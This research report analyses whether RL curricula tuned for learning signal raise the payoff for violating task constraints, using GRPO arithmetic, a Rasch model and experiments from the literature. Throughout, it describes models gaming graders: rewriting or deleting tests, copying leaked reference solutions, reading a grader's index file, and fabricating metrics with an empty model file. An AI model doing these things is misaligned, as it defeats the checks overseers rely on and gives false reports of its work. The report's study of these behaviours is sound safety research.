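# Does pressure to violate constraints rise with task difficulty in reinforcement learning curricula?

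## The claim and the terms it uses

In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts at a task, a grading procedure scores each one, and the training algorithm makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. AI companies now use it on a large scale to improve language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, at mathematics, programming and office work. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for the research institute Epoch AI. Above all, the interviewees wanted training tasks that resist cheating, because models find ways to get the score without doing the work. Some researchers and bloggers suspect that difficulty drives the cheating. They think a model gains most from breaking a task's rules when the task is nearly beyond its ability, and that developers choose such tasks for training because those teach the most.

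### Outcome rewards and the rules they leave out

Suppose a developer gives a model a small software project with a date-reading function that gets leap years wrong. The project includes a file of tests, one of which fails. The developer tells the model to make all the tests pass but forbids it to edit them. The model opens files, changes code and runs the tests until it stops. A grading program then runs the test file and returns 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. This score is an outcome reward, which is a training reward that depends only on whether the final result passes a check.

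GRPO, a common training algorithm for language models, turns such scores into changes in the model by comparing attempts at the same task. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, used it to train a model that writes code for graphics processors, with 16 attempts per task. Each attempt gets an "advantage":

advantage = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the attempt's score, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the whole group of attempts. A positive advantage raises the probability of the steps in that attempt, and a negative one lowers it.

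Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at the date bug and four pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each passing attempt gets about +1.73 and each failing attempt about −0.58. If one of the four passed because the model rewrote the failing test to accept the wrong date, that attempt also gets +1.73, and the edit to the test file becomes more likely along with everything else in the attempt. An attempt that left the tests alone and ended with an honest report of failure gets −0.58. The rule against editing tests appeared only in the instructions, and the score included no penalty for breaking it.

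A constraint is a rule like this one on how a task may be done, which the instructions either state or plainly imply. A violation is an action that breaks a constraint. If the developer had left out the sentence about the tests, the constraint would arguably still stand, since someone who asks for passing tests wants working date code. Implied constraints are less clear, though. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), whose *EvilGenie* benchmark lets coding agents edit their own test files, acknowledge that repairing an unfair test may be harmless or even desirable.

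Developers can add a missing constraint to the reward. For example, the grading program could restore the original test file before it runs, so that editing the file would earn nothing. Baronio and colleagues did something similar when their model, which had to write its code in CUDA, left the parts most worth optimizing in PyTorch, the library that the reference answer used. They gave zero reward to any response that contained PyTorch's functional operators. This approach needs a separate check for each rule, so it misses any rule that nobody has thought to check.

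The pass rate, p, is the probability that an attempt that obeys the constraints on a given task earns the reward. The violating pass rate, q, is the same probability for an attempt that breaks a constraint. The gain from violation is q − p. If rewriting the test for the date bug earns the reward 90% of the time, the gain is 0.1 for a model that fixes the bug honestly 80% of the time, and 0.88 for a model that does so 2% of the time.

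### Curricula

A curriculum is the rule that decides which training tasks a model sees, and when. The simplest curriculum presents every task in random order. Developers have a reason to be more selective because, under GRPO, a model learns only from differences within a group of attempts. If all 16 attempts pass, or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. Under such a curriculum, the date bug enters training when the model occasionally fixes it and leaves when the model fixes it routinely.

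Learning signal usually means how much a task can change the model in training. For pass-or-fail rewards, the common measure is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, and it is largest when p is 50%. Writers on curricula also use the "edge" of a model's ability or competence for tasks that it sometimes solves, but some mean a pass rate near 50% and others mean one success in 64 attempts, or about 1.6%. Much of the disagreement about difficulty comes from this difference in definition.

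### Constraint violation and reward hacking

Most experiments relevant to the claim study reward hacking, a related idea. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term for models that converge during training on unintended solutions that earn high reward. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, give a two-part test. An action meets it if the developers or users did not intend the action and it scores highly on the evaluation. They note that some authors use the term only for exploits during training, while others extend it to anything a finished model does to game a score.

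Neither part of that test depends on whether a rule forbade the action. Rewriting the date test meets both parts and breaks a stated constraint, so it is both a hack and a violation. The same is true of an example in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which a network controller raises its throughput by breaking limits on delay. In another of the book's examples, a language model learns to write long explanations because the scoring model associates length with quality, which is a hack but breaks no rule. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes an even clearer case of a hack without a violation. The company's researchers secretly added reward for the word "silver" to a writing exercise, and small models learned to use the word in run after run. In most of those runs, the instructions contained nothing against it.

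Some violations are not hacks. In the *EvilGenie* runs, Google's Gemini agent sometimes solved a problem properly, passed the tests and then deleted the test file, probably out of a habit of tidying up learned in training. Gabor and colleagues class this as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking, since it did not raise the score. Under the rule in the date task, it would be a violation with a gain of zero.

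Violations that earn reward can do so in different ways. Rewriting the tests is a grader bypass, which earns the reward without solving the task. Forbidden help makes the task easier without solving it outright. If the instructions ban outside libraries and the model uses one to parse the dates, the function still works, so a detector that looks for wrong answers with high scores will miss the violation. Hacking experiments are therefore a better guide to grader bypass than to forbidden help. They come closest to the subject of this report when the designers simply failed to write a rule down. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates these cases, where constraints were "left implicit", from cases where the score itself is flawed, but acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy.

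How a rule reaches a model strongly affects how often the model breaks it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on 97 office scenarios in which fully meeting the goal required breaking a rule. The user stated the rule in one version, and an internal document that the task pointed to contained it in another. When the software around the model pressed it to keep going until the job was done, models broke the rule in 8.5% of runs if the user had stated it and in 43.6% if it was in the document. Without that pressure, the figures were 4.7% and 32.2%. In 98.3% of the document violations under pressure, the rule's text had appeared in the run before the agent first used a work tool, so the models had rarely missed it. Models would presumably break unwritten rules even more often, though Lee and colleagues did not test that.

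Models hack less when the prompt forbids it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted cheats in text games, such as a hidden file with the solution, and varied the prompt. All five models hacked less when told to follow the rules of the game than when only given the rules, and less still when hacking was banned, but the rate did not fall to zero. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that explicit prohibitions reduce gaming substantially without ending it. So a hack rate from an experiment with no stated rule probably overstates how often the same model would break a stated one. Whether difficulty raises both rates by the same amount remains an open question.

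Benchmarks that measure violations directly would be better evidence, but they tend to vary the pressure on the model and not the difficulty of the task. Lee and colleagues tested models with and without pressure to finish. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares scenarios that demand a business result with scenarios that only reward it, and reports violation rates from 0.0% to 62.8% across 12 models.

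### How the claim took shape

In June 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, speculated in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that harder tasks might explain more cheating.

A month later, Baronio and colleagues wrote more bluntly that reward hacking typically emerges when a model's ability falls short of the task's difficulty, because the hacked answers are then likely the only ones with a positive reward. Under the GRPO formula, if one attempt in 16 passes, and it passes by editing the test, its advantage is about +3.87, more than double the +1.73 of the earlier example, and no honest attempt earns a positive advantage. The evidence for their claim was fairly thin. A small model often copied the PyTorch reference answer, which broke at least an implied constraint, since the task was to write CUDA. The team switched to a stronger model, which also hacked,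 more subtly, on tasks that combined several operations.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (October 2025) hypothesizes that a model will hack when the loophole is easier to explore than the task. The hypothesis involves the difficulty of both the loophole and the task, but the experiment varied only the loophole. When the researchers disguised a leaked answer as a small addition problem, the model took longer to exploit it, yet the reward ended close to its maximum in every condition.

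*EvilGenie* (November 2025, revised May 2026) reports that Anthropic's newer reasoning models hacked less on its fixed set of problems. Gabor and colleagues caution that they "can not rule out" that hacking has moved to harder tasks, but they did not test this.

The fullest statement of the claim came in July 2026 from the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2026), in *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*. 1a3orn asks why models still hack even though companies keep fixing the training tasks that reward hacking. One proposed answer is that the ideal training task is difficult enough that the model fails when given one try but passes when given 64, so models spend much of their training close to failure, in a state that inclines them to cut corners. Another answer concerns training tasks that never reward a model for giving up. 1a3orn calls these guesses "speculative and uncertain", but treats the point about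 ideal tasks as well established. By August, people who had taken up the argument were stating it with far fewer hedges, presenting it as the main explanation for current models' misbehaviour and proposing easier training tasks as the cure.

Prime Intellect had already reached a different conclusion in May 2026. In its experiments, models of one to three billion parameters hacked least on tasks of moderate difficulty and more on tasks that were too easy or too hard. Whether this contradicts 1a3orn depends on what pass rate counts as moderate.

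### Four premises

None of these writers lays the whole argument out. Assembled from their pieces, it runs:

1. Harder tasks raise the gain from violation, q − p.
2. The tasks that teach a model most are tasks on which this gain is large.
3. Models act on the gain.
4. Training on such tasks makes the behaviour last.

The conclusion is that a developer who tunes a curriculum for learning signal also maximizes the conflict between the reward and the constraints.

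Premise 1 seems to hold for the date bug, because rewriting a test takes the same effort however hard the bug is to fix, so a harder bug lowers p but not q. The premise is less obvious for forbidden help, where a harder task should lower q too. It fails for test edits if the grading program restores the test file.

Premise 2 depends on which pass rate is best for learning. Assuming, as before, that a rewritten test passes nine times in ten, the gain from rewriting the test is about 0.88 if the model learns most from tasks it solves once in 64 attempts. If it learns most from tasks it solves half the time, the gain is 0.4, which is still large but less than half as big.

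Premise 3 can come true in two ways. A model may work out during an attempt that editing the tests would let it pass, and then edit them. Or it may edit them by chance, after which training amplifies the behavior. The second can happen even if the behavior is rare at first. When Prime Intellect rewarded the word "Tuesday" in stories about an ancient forest, the share of stories containing it rose from 0.16% to 47.7% after 100 training steps. No constraint forbade the word, however, so the run does not show how much a stated rule would have slowed the increase.

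Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues provide some support for premise 4. They compared four pairs of open models, where one model in each pair had received further reinforcement learning. That training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170% on tasks unlike the ones in training, most of which did not explicitly ban the exploit. Premise 4 requires comparing the effects of hard and easy training tasks, which they did not do.

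Even if all four premises hold, "maximizes" is too strong. They imply only that the gain from violating a constraint is large on the tasks that teach the most. If q stays fixed, that gain is largest at p = 0, where every honest attempt fails and only a violation can earn the reward.

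## What a violation gains on easy, hard and impossible tasks

A harder task lowers p by definition, so premise 1 depends on how difficulty affects q. In the date task, a harder bug leaves q unchanged if the model rewrites the test, but lowers q if the model uses a banned library, because it will fail to fix a hard enough bug even with the library. Difficulty therefore affects the gain from a grader bypass differently from the gain from forbidden help.

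The gain matters because it determines how much extra reward a model collects by breaking the constraint more often. If a share h of its attempts contain the violation, its average reward on the task is

(1 − h)p + hq = p + h(q − p)

Each extra percentage point of violations adds (q − p)/100 to the average reward. When q = p, the violation rate does not affect the reward. When q < p, violations lower the reward, and training tends to remove them even if nobody penalizes them.

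### Grader bypass

In a grader bypass, the model avoids the part of the task that makes it hard, so q hardly changes with difficulty. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* gives a nearly pure example. For some training runs, the researchers altered the checker for a set of maths problems to accept either the correct answer or any negative number. A negative answer earned full reward on every problem, so q was 1 and the gain was 1 − p. The trained models often reasoned as usual and then put a minus sign in front of the result. The prompt told them to solve the question without cheating, so they broke a stated rule, though a very general one.

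*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a more realistic case. The benchmark gives AI agents multi-step jobs such as searching logs and building data pipelines. One job was to build and evaluate a predictive model in five steps, but the submission checker only looked for a model file and a report with three numbers. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker's code, made up plausible numbers and saved an empty model file. The same trick would have passed that checker on a much harder prediction problem. The prompts didn't forbid shortcuts, so the constraint was only implied. A second check, which recomputed the results on hidden data, exposed the fabrication. In training, that check would have put q near zero, so q depends far more on the grader than on the task.

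When q is constant, the gain rises by one point for each point that p falls, and this rate does not change at the edge of ability, however that edge is defined.

Impossible tasks are also useful for measuring q. *Truthgate* (2026) defines a task as impossible if no solution consistent with its specification passes its visible tests. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) builds such tasks from ordinary coding problems, either by changing one expected value in the tests or by making the tests contradict each other. Since p is zero on these tasks, every pass is a violation, and the pass rate equals h × q. The violation rate h cannot exceed 1, so q is at least as high as the pass rate.

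With prompts worded to discourage cheating, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 54% of the time on the contradictory version of SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, so its q is at least 0.54. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, found that four newer models hacked 78% to 100% of *ImpossibleBench* tasks. If those hacks earned passes, as the benchmark's scoring implies, 0.95 is a reasonable q for a bypass by current models, at least when the tests are open to special-casing.

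*ImpossibleBench* also reports that more capable models generally cheat more, although the newer Claude models in its sample cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Since p is zero for every model on these tasks, a higher cheating rate must come from a higher h, a higher q or both. If capability does raise q, the pass rate alone does not determine the gain. A weak model and a strong model may each solve a task in 2% of attempts, but the strong one could be much better at getting around the grader.

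Some evidence on q also comes from tasks that are not impossible. In the text games used by Roth and colleagues, models that read a planted file with the answer won more often, consistently across games. Nothing in the prompt forbade opening the file, so this constraint was implied. The designers made the word game Wordle harder by cutting the guesses from six to two. That hurts an honest player badly, but a player who has read the secret word needs only one guess. The win-rate comparison may understate how useful the hack is, because it compares games in which the model hacked with games in which it did not, and models may hack mainly in games that are going badly.

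A bypass can lose reward if it succeeds less often than an honest attempt. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) points to tasks with few possible answers, such as true-or-false questions, where a model can skip the reasoning and guess. Guessing breaks at most an implied constraint. A true-or-false guess is right half the time, so the gain is 0.5 − p, where p is the chance that an honest attempt succeeds. The gain is negative whenever honest reasoning is right more than half the time. Honest attempts are rarely right much less than half the time, so the gain stays small even on the hardest questions.

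### Forbidden help

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* shows that breaking the same rule can either help an agent do the work or let it skip the work. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni took 89 command-line tasks and added a folder containing the reference solution and the grader's tests. In one condition, the prompt warned that the environment might contain an information leak and told the agent not to exploit it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was trying to crack an archive's password with a long list of common passwords, which would have taken hours. It looked up the method in the reference solution, learned that the cracking program's default mode was enough, and ran the crack itself. Under the same prompt, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro copied the reference solution for another task straight into place.

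The Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, offers a simple way to put numbers on help. It places a test-taker's ability a and a task's difficulty d on one scale and predicts the pass rate from the difference:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

The pass rate is 50% when ability equals difficulty, as *ZPD Detector* (2026) notes in presenting a method for choosing training data. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) applies the same formula to coding agents.

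Now suppose that breaking a rule is worth an extra amount δ of ability:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d + δ)))

This second formula is the author's own illustration, not an established result about rule-breaking. The closest published work, *Staying in the Sweet Spot* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), describes a training method that shows a model the opening part of a worked solution and adjusts the length until the model passes about half the time. To predict the right length, the method assumes that difficulty falls in proportion to the share of the solution shown, and fits a logistic curve to the results. These hints break no rule because the trainers supply them, but a model that read part of a solution against instructions would presumably get much the same boost.

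A violation that helps by δ multiplies the odds of passing, p/(1 − p), by e^δ, so δ = 2 multiplies them by 7.4 and turns a 50% pass rate into 88%. *CWE-bench* (2026) fits the Rasch model to 11 current agents on 250 security tasks. On the task of median difficulty, the model predicts a pass rate of 77% for the top group, which includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and 42% for the bottom group. These rates are about 1.5 apart on the ability scale, so a violation with δ = 2 would more than make up for the gap between the two groups.

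To find where help gains the most, write x for a − d and G(x) for the gain. The slope of a logistic curve at any point is the pass rate times one minus the pass rate, so

G′(x) = q(1 − q) − p(1 − p)

The slope is zero when q(1 − q) = p(1 − p). That requires either q = p, which cannot happen if δ is positive, or q = 1 − p. Because the logistic curve is symmetric, 1 − p is the pass rate at −x. So q = 1 − p means that x + δ = −x, or x = −δ/2. The pass rate there is

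p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ/2))

and the gain is 1 − 2p. This is a maximum, since the gain is positive everywhere and shrinks towards zero at both extremes. On very easy tasks the model passes with or without help, and on very hard ones it fails with or without help.

With δ = 2, the gain is largest on tasks where help raises the pass rate from 0.27 to 0.73. The table compares this kind of help with a bypass that works 95% of the time.

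| Pass rate p | q with help | Gain from help | q/p with help | Gain from bypass | q/p with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 0.05 | 1.1 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 1.9 |
| 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 2.7 | 0.68 | 3.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 6.6 | 0.93 | 47.5 |
| 0 (impossible) | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.95 | undefined |

From the first row to the third, both gains rise, consistent with premise 1. As the pass rate falls below 0.27, the gain from the bypass keeps rising but the gain from forbidden help falls, so the premise is false for help. The blog post *We need to RL less* suggests replacing tasks that a model passes about once in 64 tries with tasks that it passes about once in four. In this model, that switch would lower the gain from 0.93 to 0.70 for the bypass but raise it from 0.09 to 0.46 for help.

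The stronger the help, the lower the pass rate at which its gain peaks. With δ = 1, the peak is at a pass rate of 0.38, where the gain is only 0.24. With δ = 4, it is at 0.12, with a gain of 0.76. With δ = 8, it is at about 0.02, where help turns a near-certain failure into a near-certain pass and is hard to distinguish from a bypass. However weak the help, the peak is never at a pass rate above 0.5.

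The rise and fall in the gain does not depend on the logistic curve, since any pass-rate curve that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 gives no gain at either end and some gain in between. The logistic form determines only the exact location of the peak. A chance of guessing correctly, which Li and colleagues include in their formula, also moves the peak. If a model can guess the answer a quarter of the time, as in a four-way multiple-choice question, the peak for δ = 2 moves from a pass rate of 0.27 to 0.45, and the gain there shrinks from 0.46 to 0.35.

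More depends on the assumption that help is worth the same δ on every task. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes two ways to relax the Rasch model, by letting ability matter more on some questions than on others and by letting a particular language model suit a particular question. With either change, the same banned tool can give quite different gains on two tasks with the same pass rate.

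Help may also become more valuable as tasks get harder. In Tower of Hanoi, one of the text games that Roth and colleagues used, the player moves a stack of disks between pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The designers planted a bug that let players break this rule. With three disks, an honest player needs at least seven moves and a player who exploits the bug needs five. With seven disks, the honest minimum is 127 moves, while 13 are enough with the bug. A δ that grows like this pushes the peak towards harder tasks. If δ grows as fast as the difficulty, q stops falling and the help has become a bypass.

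### Violations that pay nothing, save effort or take skill

For many constraints, a violation doesn't help the model pass. Suppose the developer of the date project also asks for comments in British spelling. A model that ignores this passes the tests as often as one that complies, so q = p and the gain is zero at every difficulty. If the grader needs a particular output format, breaking the format rule makes the attempt fail, and the gain is −p. A harder curriculum therefore doesn't make the reward favor either violation. Benchmarks tend to leave such rules out. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, for example, tests whether agents that understand a constraint break it when doing so improves a performance metric, so its violation rates are little evidence about constraints that agents gain nothing by breaking.

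Other violations save work without raising the pass rate. In one of Thaman's tasks, an agent had to search a 50-megabyte log for entries that met certain conditions, which takes about eight tool calls when done honestly. OpenAI's o3 found an index file that belonged to the grader and copied the answers from it in two calls. Without access to the file, the same agent solved the task honestly. The task description never mentioned the file, so the constraint was again implied. If p is already close to 1, the gain is close to zero, and a pure outcome reward favours both routes about equally. Saving work matters more when attempts can run out of time. Thaman's agents had 15 minutes per task, so on a job that takes an honest agent 20 minutes, the same shortcut would turn a failure into a pass. A reward that favours short attempts would also encourage the shortcut.

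Some exploits are themselves hard to find. Roth and colleagues hid the answer to a Wordle game at six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the prompt told the model where the file was. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and surrounded by decoys, and the key was in another folder. The models used the answer less often at each harder level, and two of the five used it every time at the easiest level and never at any other. The experiment measured the violation rate, not q, but a model gains nothing from a file it cannot find.

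Suppose a model that looks for an exploit finds it with probability f, the exploit then works with probability s, and a model that finds none returns to honest work with no loss. If honest work succeeds with probability p, the model's overall chance of success is q = fs + (1 − f)p, and the gain from looking is f(s − p). If f is the same on every task, this gain is smaller than when the model always finds the exploit, but it still rises steadily as the task gets harder. With f = 0.1 and s = 0.95, it reaches only 0.095 on an impossible task, where p = 0.

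The rise could stop or reverse if exploits become harder to find as tasks become harder. This is plausible because people who write harder tasks often write stricter graders. Thaman's harder task variants nearly doubled the honest work, from a median of 12 tool calls to 23, and Thaman says they left the available exploits unchanged. But the variants also had stricter format requirements and extra hidden checks, which could make a faked result less likely to pass, so they don't cleanly test what happens when p falls and q stays constant.

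Training can also raise f, as it did for the disguised answers in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* But those answers were disguised as easy sums. With an encrypted file, the model might never succeed even once, so training would have nothing to reinforce.

### Difference and ratio

The first formula in this section gives the reward for violating more often as q − p, so this difference is the natural measure for a model that is trying to maximize reward. The ratio q/p measures how many times as often a violating attempt succeeds as an honest one. For forbidden help, the ratio can rise while the difference falls. With δ = 2, lowering the honest pass rate from 0.27 to 0.02 raises the ratio from 2.7 to 6.6 but reduces the difference from 0.46 to 0.11. As the task gets harder, the ratio for help keeps rising towards e^δ, or 7.4, while the ratio for a bypass grows without limit.

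If 1% of attempts break the constraint, the ratio determines what share of the successful attempts contain the violation. On a task with a pass rate of 0.90, that share is about 1% for both help and bypass. On a task with a pass rate of 0.02, it is about 6% for help and 32% for the bypass. On an impossible task with a bypass, it is 100%. Some developers train a model by having it imitate its own successful attempts, in which case these shares become the violation rates in the model's training data.

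GRPO falls between the two measures, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to hard tasks, where few attempts pass. If violations are still rare and the groups are large, the average push towards the violation is proportional to (q − p)/√(p(1 − p)). For forbidden help, this is largest where q is one half, at a pass rate of p = 1/(1 + e^δ). With δ = 2, that is 0.12, whereas q − p is largest at 0.27. In practice the groups are small, and at a pass rate of 0.02, a group of 16 honest attempts contains no success 72% of the time. If one of the 16 uses a banned library and passes, it will usually be the only success for GRPO to reinforce.

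## Which tasks teach a model most

Premise 2 is about the tasks that teach a model most, but curriculum researchers disagree about which tasks those are. Theory suggests that a model learns most from tasks it passes about half the time, and many published methods for choosing training tasks follow it. Other researchers and developers want much harder tasks, including some that a model solves in fewer than 1% of attempts.

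### Where p(1 − p) comes from

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task and k of them pass, so the average score is k/8. In the simplest version of the training algorithm, each attempt's advantage is its score minus that average. A pass gets 1 − k/8 and a failure gets −k/8. With four passes, each pass gets +0.5 and each failure gets −0.5. With one pass, the pass gets +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. With no passes, or with eight, every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change.

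The average squared advantage measures how strongly such a group can move the model, whatever the direction:

[k(1 − k/8)² + (8 − k)(k/8)²] / 8 = (k/8)(1 − k/8)

For k passes in eight attempts, (k/8)(1 − k/8) is 0.25 for four passes, 0.19 for two, 0.11 for one and zero for none. Replacing k/8 with p gives p(1 − p), the variance of a score that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its slope is 1 − 2p, so it peaks at p = 0.5.

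The same expression turns up in the average update. Let u be the average change to the model that would make a passing attempt more likely, and v the average change that would make a failing attempt more likely. A share p of attempts pass and push the model along u with weight 1 − p. A share 1 − p fail and push it along v with weight −p. The total is

p(1 − p)u − (1 − p)p·v = p(1 − p)(u − v)

GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores, which is √(p(1 − p)), so its average update is √(p(1 − p)) × (u − v). *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) derives this formula. The update is still largest at a pass rate of 50%, but it falls more slowly away from that point. If u − v is the same on every task, a task with a pass rate of 2% gives 28% of the maximum update under GRPO and 8% without the division.

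Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) find in *LILO* that GRPO's division by the standard deviation entirely removes the effect of p on the size of the update. This is compatible with the formula above because they calculate the size of individual updates, including noise, while the formula gives what remains after the noise averages out.

The pass rate p also determines the probability that a group of G attempts contains both passes and failures, which is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

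| Pass rate p | p(1 − p) | Chance that a group of 8 is mixed | Chance that a group of 64 is mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 99% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 90% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 57% | over 99% |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 15% | 73% |
| 0.004 | 0.004 | 3% | 23% |

Larger groups make hard tasks usable but require many more attempts per task. They don't change p(1 − p), which describes a single attempt.

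The theory has two gaps. First, Foster and colleagues and Li and colleagues both derive upper limits on the improvement from one update, and these limits are proportional to p(1 − p). They imply that tasks with success rates near 0% or 100% can't teach much, but not that a task at 50% teaches more than a task at 20%, where the limit is still 64% of its maximum. Second, the term u − v differs from task to task, and Mahrooghi and colleagues acknowledge that p alone doesn't fix the size of the update. If a rare success on a hard task looks very unlike the failures around it, u − v could be large enough to partly offset the small p(1 − p).

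### Curricula built around a 50% pass rate

The most direct way to use the theory is to have the model try more tasks than needed and train on the best. At each training step, Foster and colleagues drew four times as many maths problems as they needed, had the model attempt each one eight times, and trained on the quarter with the highest p(1 − p). They tested this with three training algorithms on two small models, Rho-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

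In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) had their model attempt each problem 16 times. They discarded any problem whose pass rate fell outside a band such as 20% to 80%, and drew replacements until the batch was full.

Both methods make attempts on problems that they then discard. Predicting the pass rate avoids this. Mahrooghi and colleagues trained a small language model to read a problem and estimate √(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate of the model in training, then usually picked the problem with the highest estimate from a random sample. Taking the square root of the variance doesn't change how tasks rank, so the target is still 50%. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty Be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, kept a running estimate of each problem's pass rate from past attempts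 and chose the problems closest to a target, typically 50%.

All four methods beat training on randomly chosen problems. The table gives the gain in test accuracy on maths, in percentage points.

| Work | Models | Gain over random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues | 1B and 1.5B | 1.6 to 2.7 |
| Bae and colleagues | 3B and 7B | 4.2 and 4.5 |
| Mahrooghi and colleagues | five, from 1B to 7B | 2.7 to 4.3 |
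| Qu and colleagues | 1.5B and 7B | 3.3 and 2.9 |

The training savings look more impressive, but most of the figures count steps rather than computation. Foster and colleagues matched the best accuracy of ordinary training in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps. With PPO, one of their three algorithms, the extra attempts lengthened each step from 220 to 280 seconds, so a 2.5-fold saving in steps was about a twofold saving in time. Mahrooghi and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving both methods eight graphics processors, with their own method using one of its eight for the predictor. It still needed 28% to 64% fewer steps than plain GRPO on a pool of over three million problems.

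It is less clear that the gains come from targeting a 50% pass rate. Qu and colleagues compared their method with dynamic sampling, an existing technique that has no target pass rate and only discards problems whose attempts all pass or all fail. The two performed about equally well. Across five maths benchmarks, the 1.5B model averaged 52.0% with dynamic sampling and 51.8% with the target, and the 7B model averaged 62.4% and 62.2%. The targeted method used only about a quarter as many attempts. For these models, most of the benefit seems to come from avoiding problems that teach the model nothing.

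A result from Bae and colleagues complicates this. When they discarded only the problems that the model always failed, their 3B model averaged 24.9% over five benchmarks, compared with 26.3% for plain GRPO. The gap is small, though, and one benchmark has so few problems that its score moves in steps of 3.3 points.

The best evidence that moderate difficulty matters in itself comes from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qu and colleagues trained a model on it with PPO, which doesn't need to compare attempts within a group, and allowed one attempt per problem. Choosing problems by predicted pass rate raised accuracy from 62.3% to 69.1%. With only one attempt per problem, the gain can't have come from avoiding uniform groups. The obvious explanation is that moderately hard problems give a larger learning signal.

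Targeting a pass rate can also backfire if the predictions are poor. Mahrooghi and colleagues tested an earlier method, Prompt Curriculum Learning, which predicts the pass rate and picks problems near a chosen value. It performed worse than plain GRPO on four of their five models.

Moderately hard problems also run out as a model improves. When one of Foster and colleagues' models came close to 95% accuracy on its training problems, they had to draw eight candidates for each problem they needed, to get enough that the model still sometimes failed. One way around this is to make overly hard problems easier, as Li and colleagues did with their partial solutions, which they adjusted to keep the success rate on each problem near 50%. Their models averaged 10.0 points more than with GRPO over six maths benchmarks, and 3.8 points more than with the best earlier method that used supplied solutions.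 However, they also trained the models to imitate the hints, so some of the gain probably comes from imitation rather than difficulty.

Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter*, selected problems within a range of success rates and gave the most hints on the hardest ones. They removed the hints during training, starting with the least important, until the model was working on the original hard problems without help. A 1.5B model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 55.5% to 62.6%, slightly above a 32B model's 62.0%.

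### Curricula built around rare successes

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues built a curriculum that sorts maths problems by how many attempts a model needs to solve them. They let the model try each problem up to 256 times and averaged the number of the first successful attempt over three runs. A problem is Easy if the first attempt succeeds, Medium if it takes 2 to 8 attempts, Hard if it takes 9 to 32, Frontier if it takes 33 to 256, and Beyond if none of the 256 succeeds.

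A model with pass rate p needs 1/p attempts on average to get its first success, so the Frontier band corresponds to pass rates from about 3% down to 0.4%. If the model makes eight attempts at a Frontier problem, the chance that all eight fail is between 78% and 97%.

Cai and colleagues focus on these problems because they think ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. To test this, they measured the share of test problems that a model solves at least once in 256 attempts. Averaged over five models, ordinary training lowered this share by 0.5 percentage points, while their curriculum raised it by 9.8. Before training, the models failed on 538 problems in total, and 226 of these became solvable.

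This is weaker evidence for training on very hard tasks than it seems. Each round began with the model imitating 20 to 43 worked solutions from a teacher model, which may explain much of the improvement. The rounds also covered a wider range of difficulty than the names suggest. Only seven of the 15 rounds (three per model) excluded problems easier than Frontier. All three rounds for Qwen3-8B used problems rated Medium and above, and about 81% of those were Medium at the start. That model also did worse on two of the three benchmarks than it did with ordinary training.

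The first round allows a rough comparison between narrow and wide difficulty ranges. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained only on Beyond problems, and the number of problems that counted as Easy for it rose from 141 to 1,070. Qwen2.5-7B trained on everything from Medium upwards, and its count of Easy problems rose from 24 to 650. Both models improved a great deal, so very hard problems don't seem necessary for such gains.

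Industry practice is harder to pin down. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people, nine on calls and nine in writing. They give the minimum pass rate as "around 2-3%" and also as one success in 64 or 128 attempts, which is 1.6% or 0.8%. These figures don't quite match, but they fit better if the second is a practical test for the first. A task with a true pass rate of 2% has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts and a 92% chance in 128.

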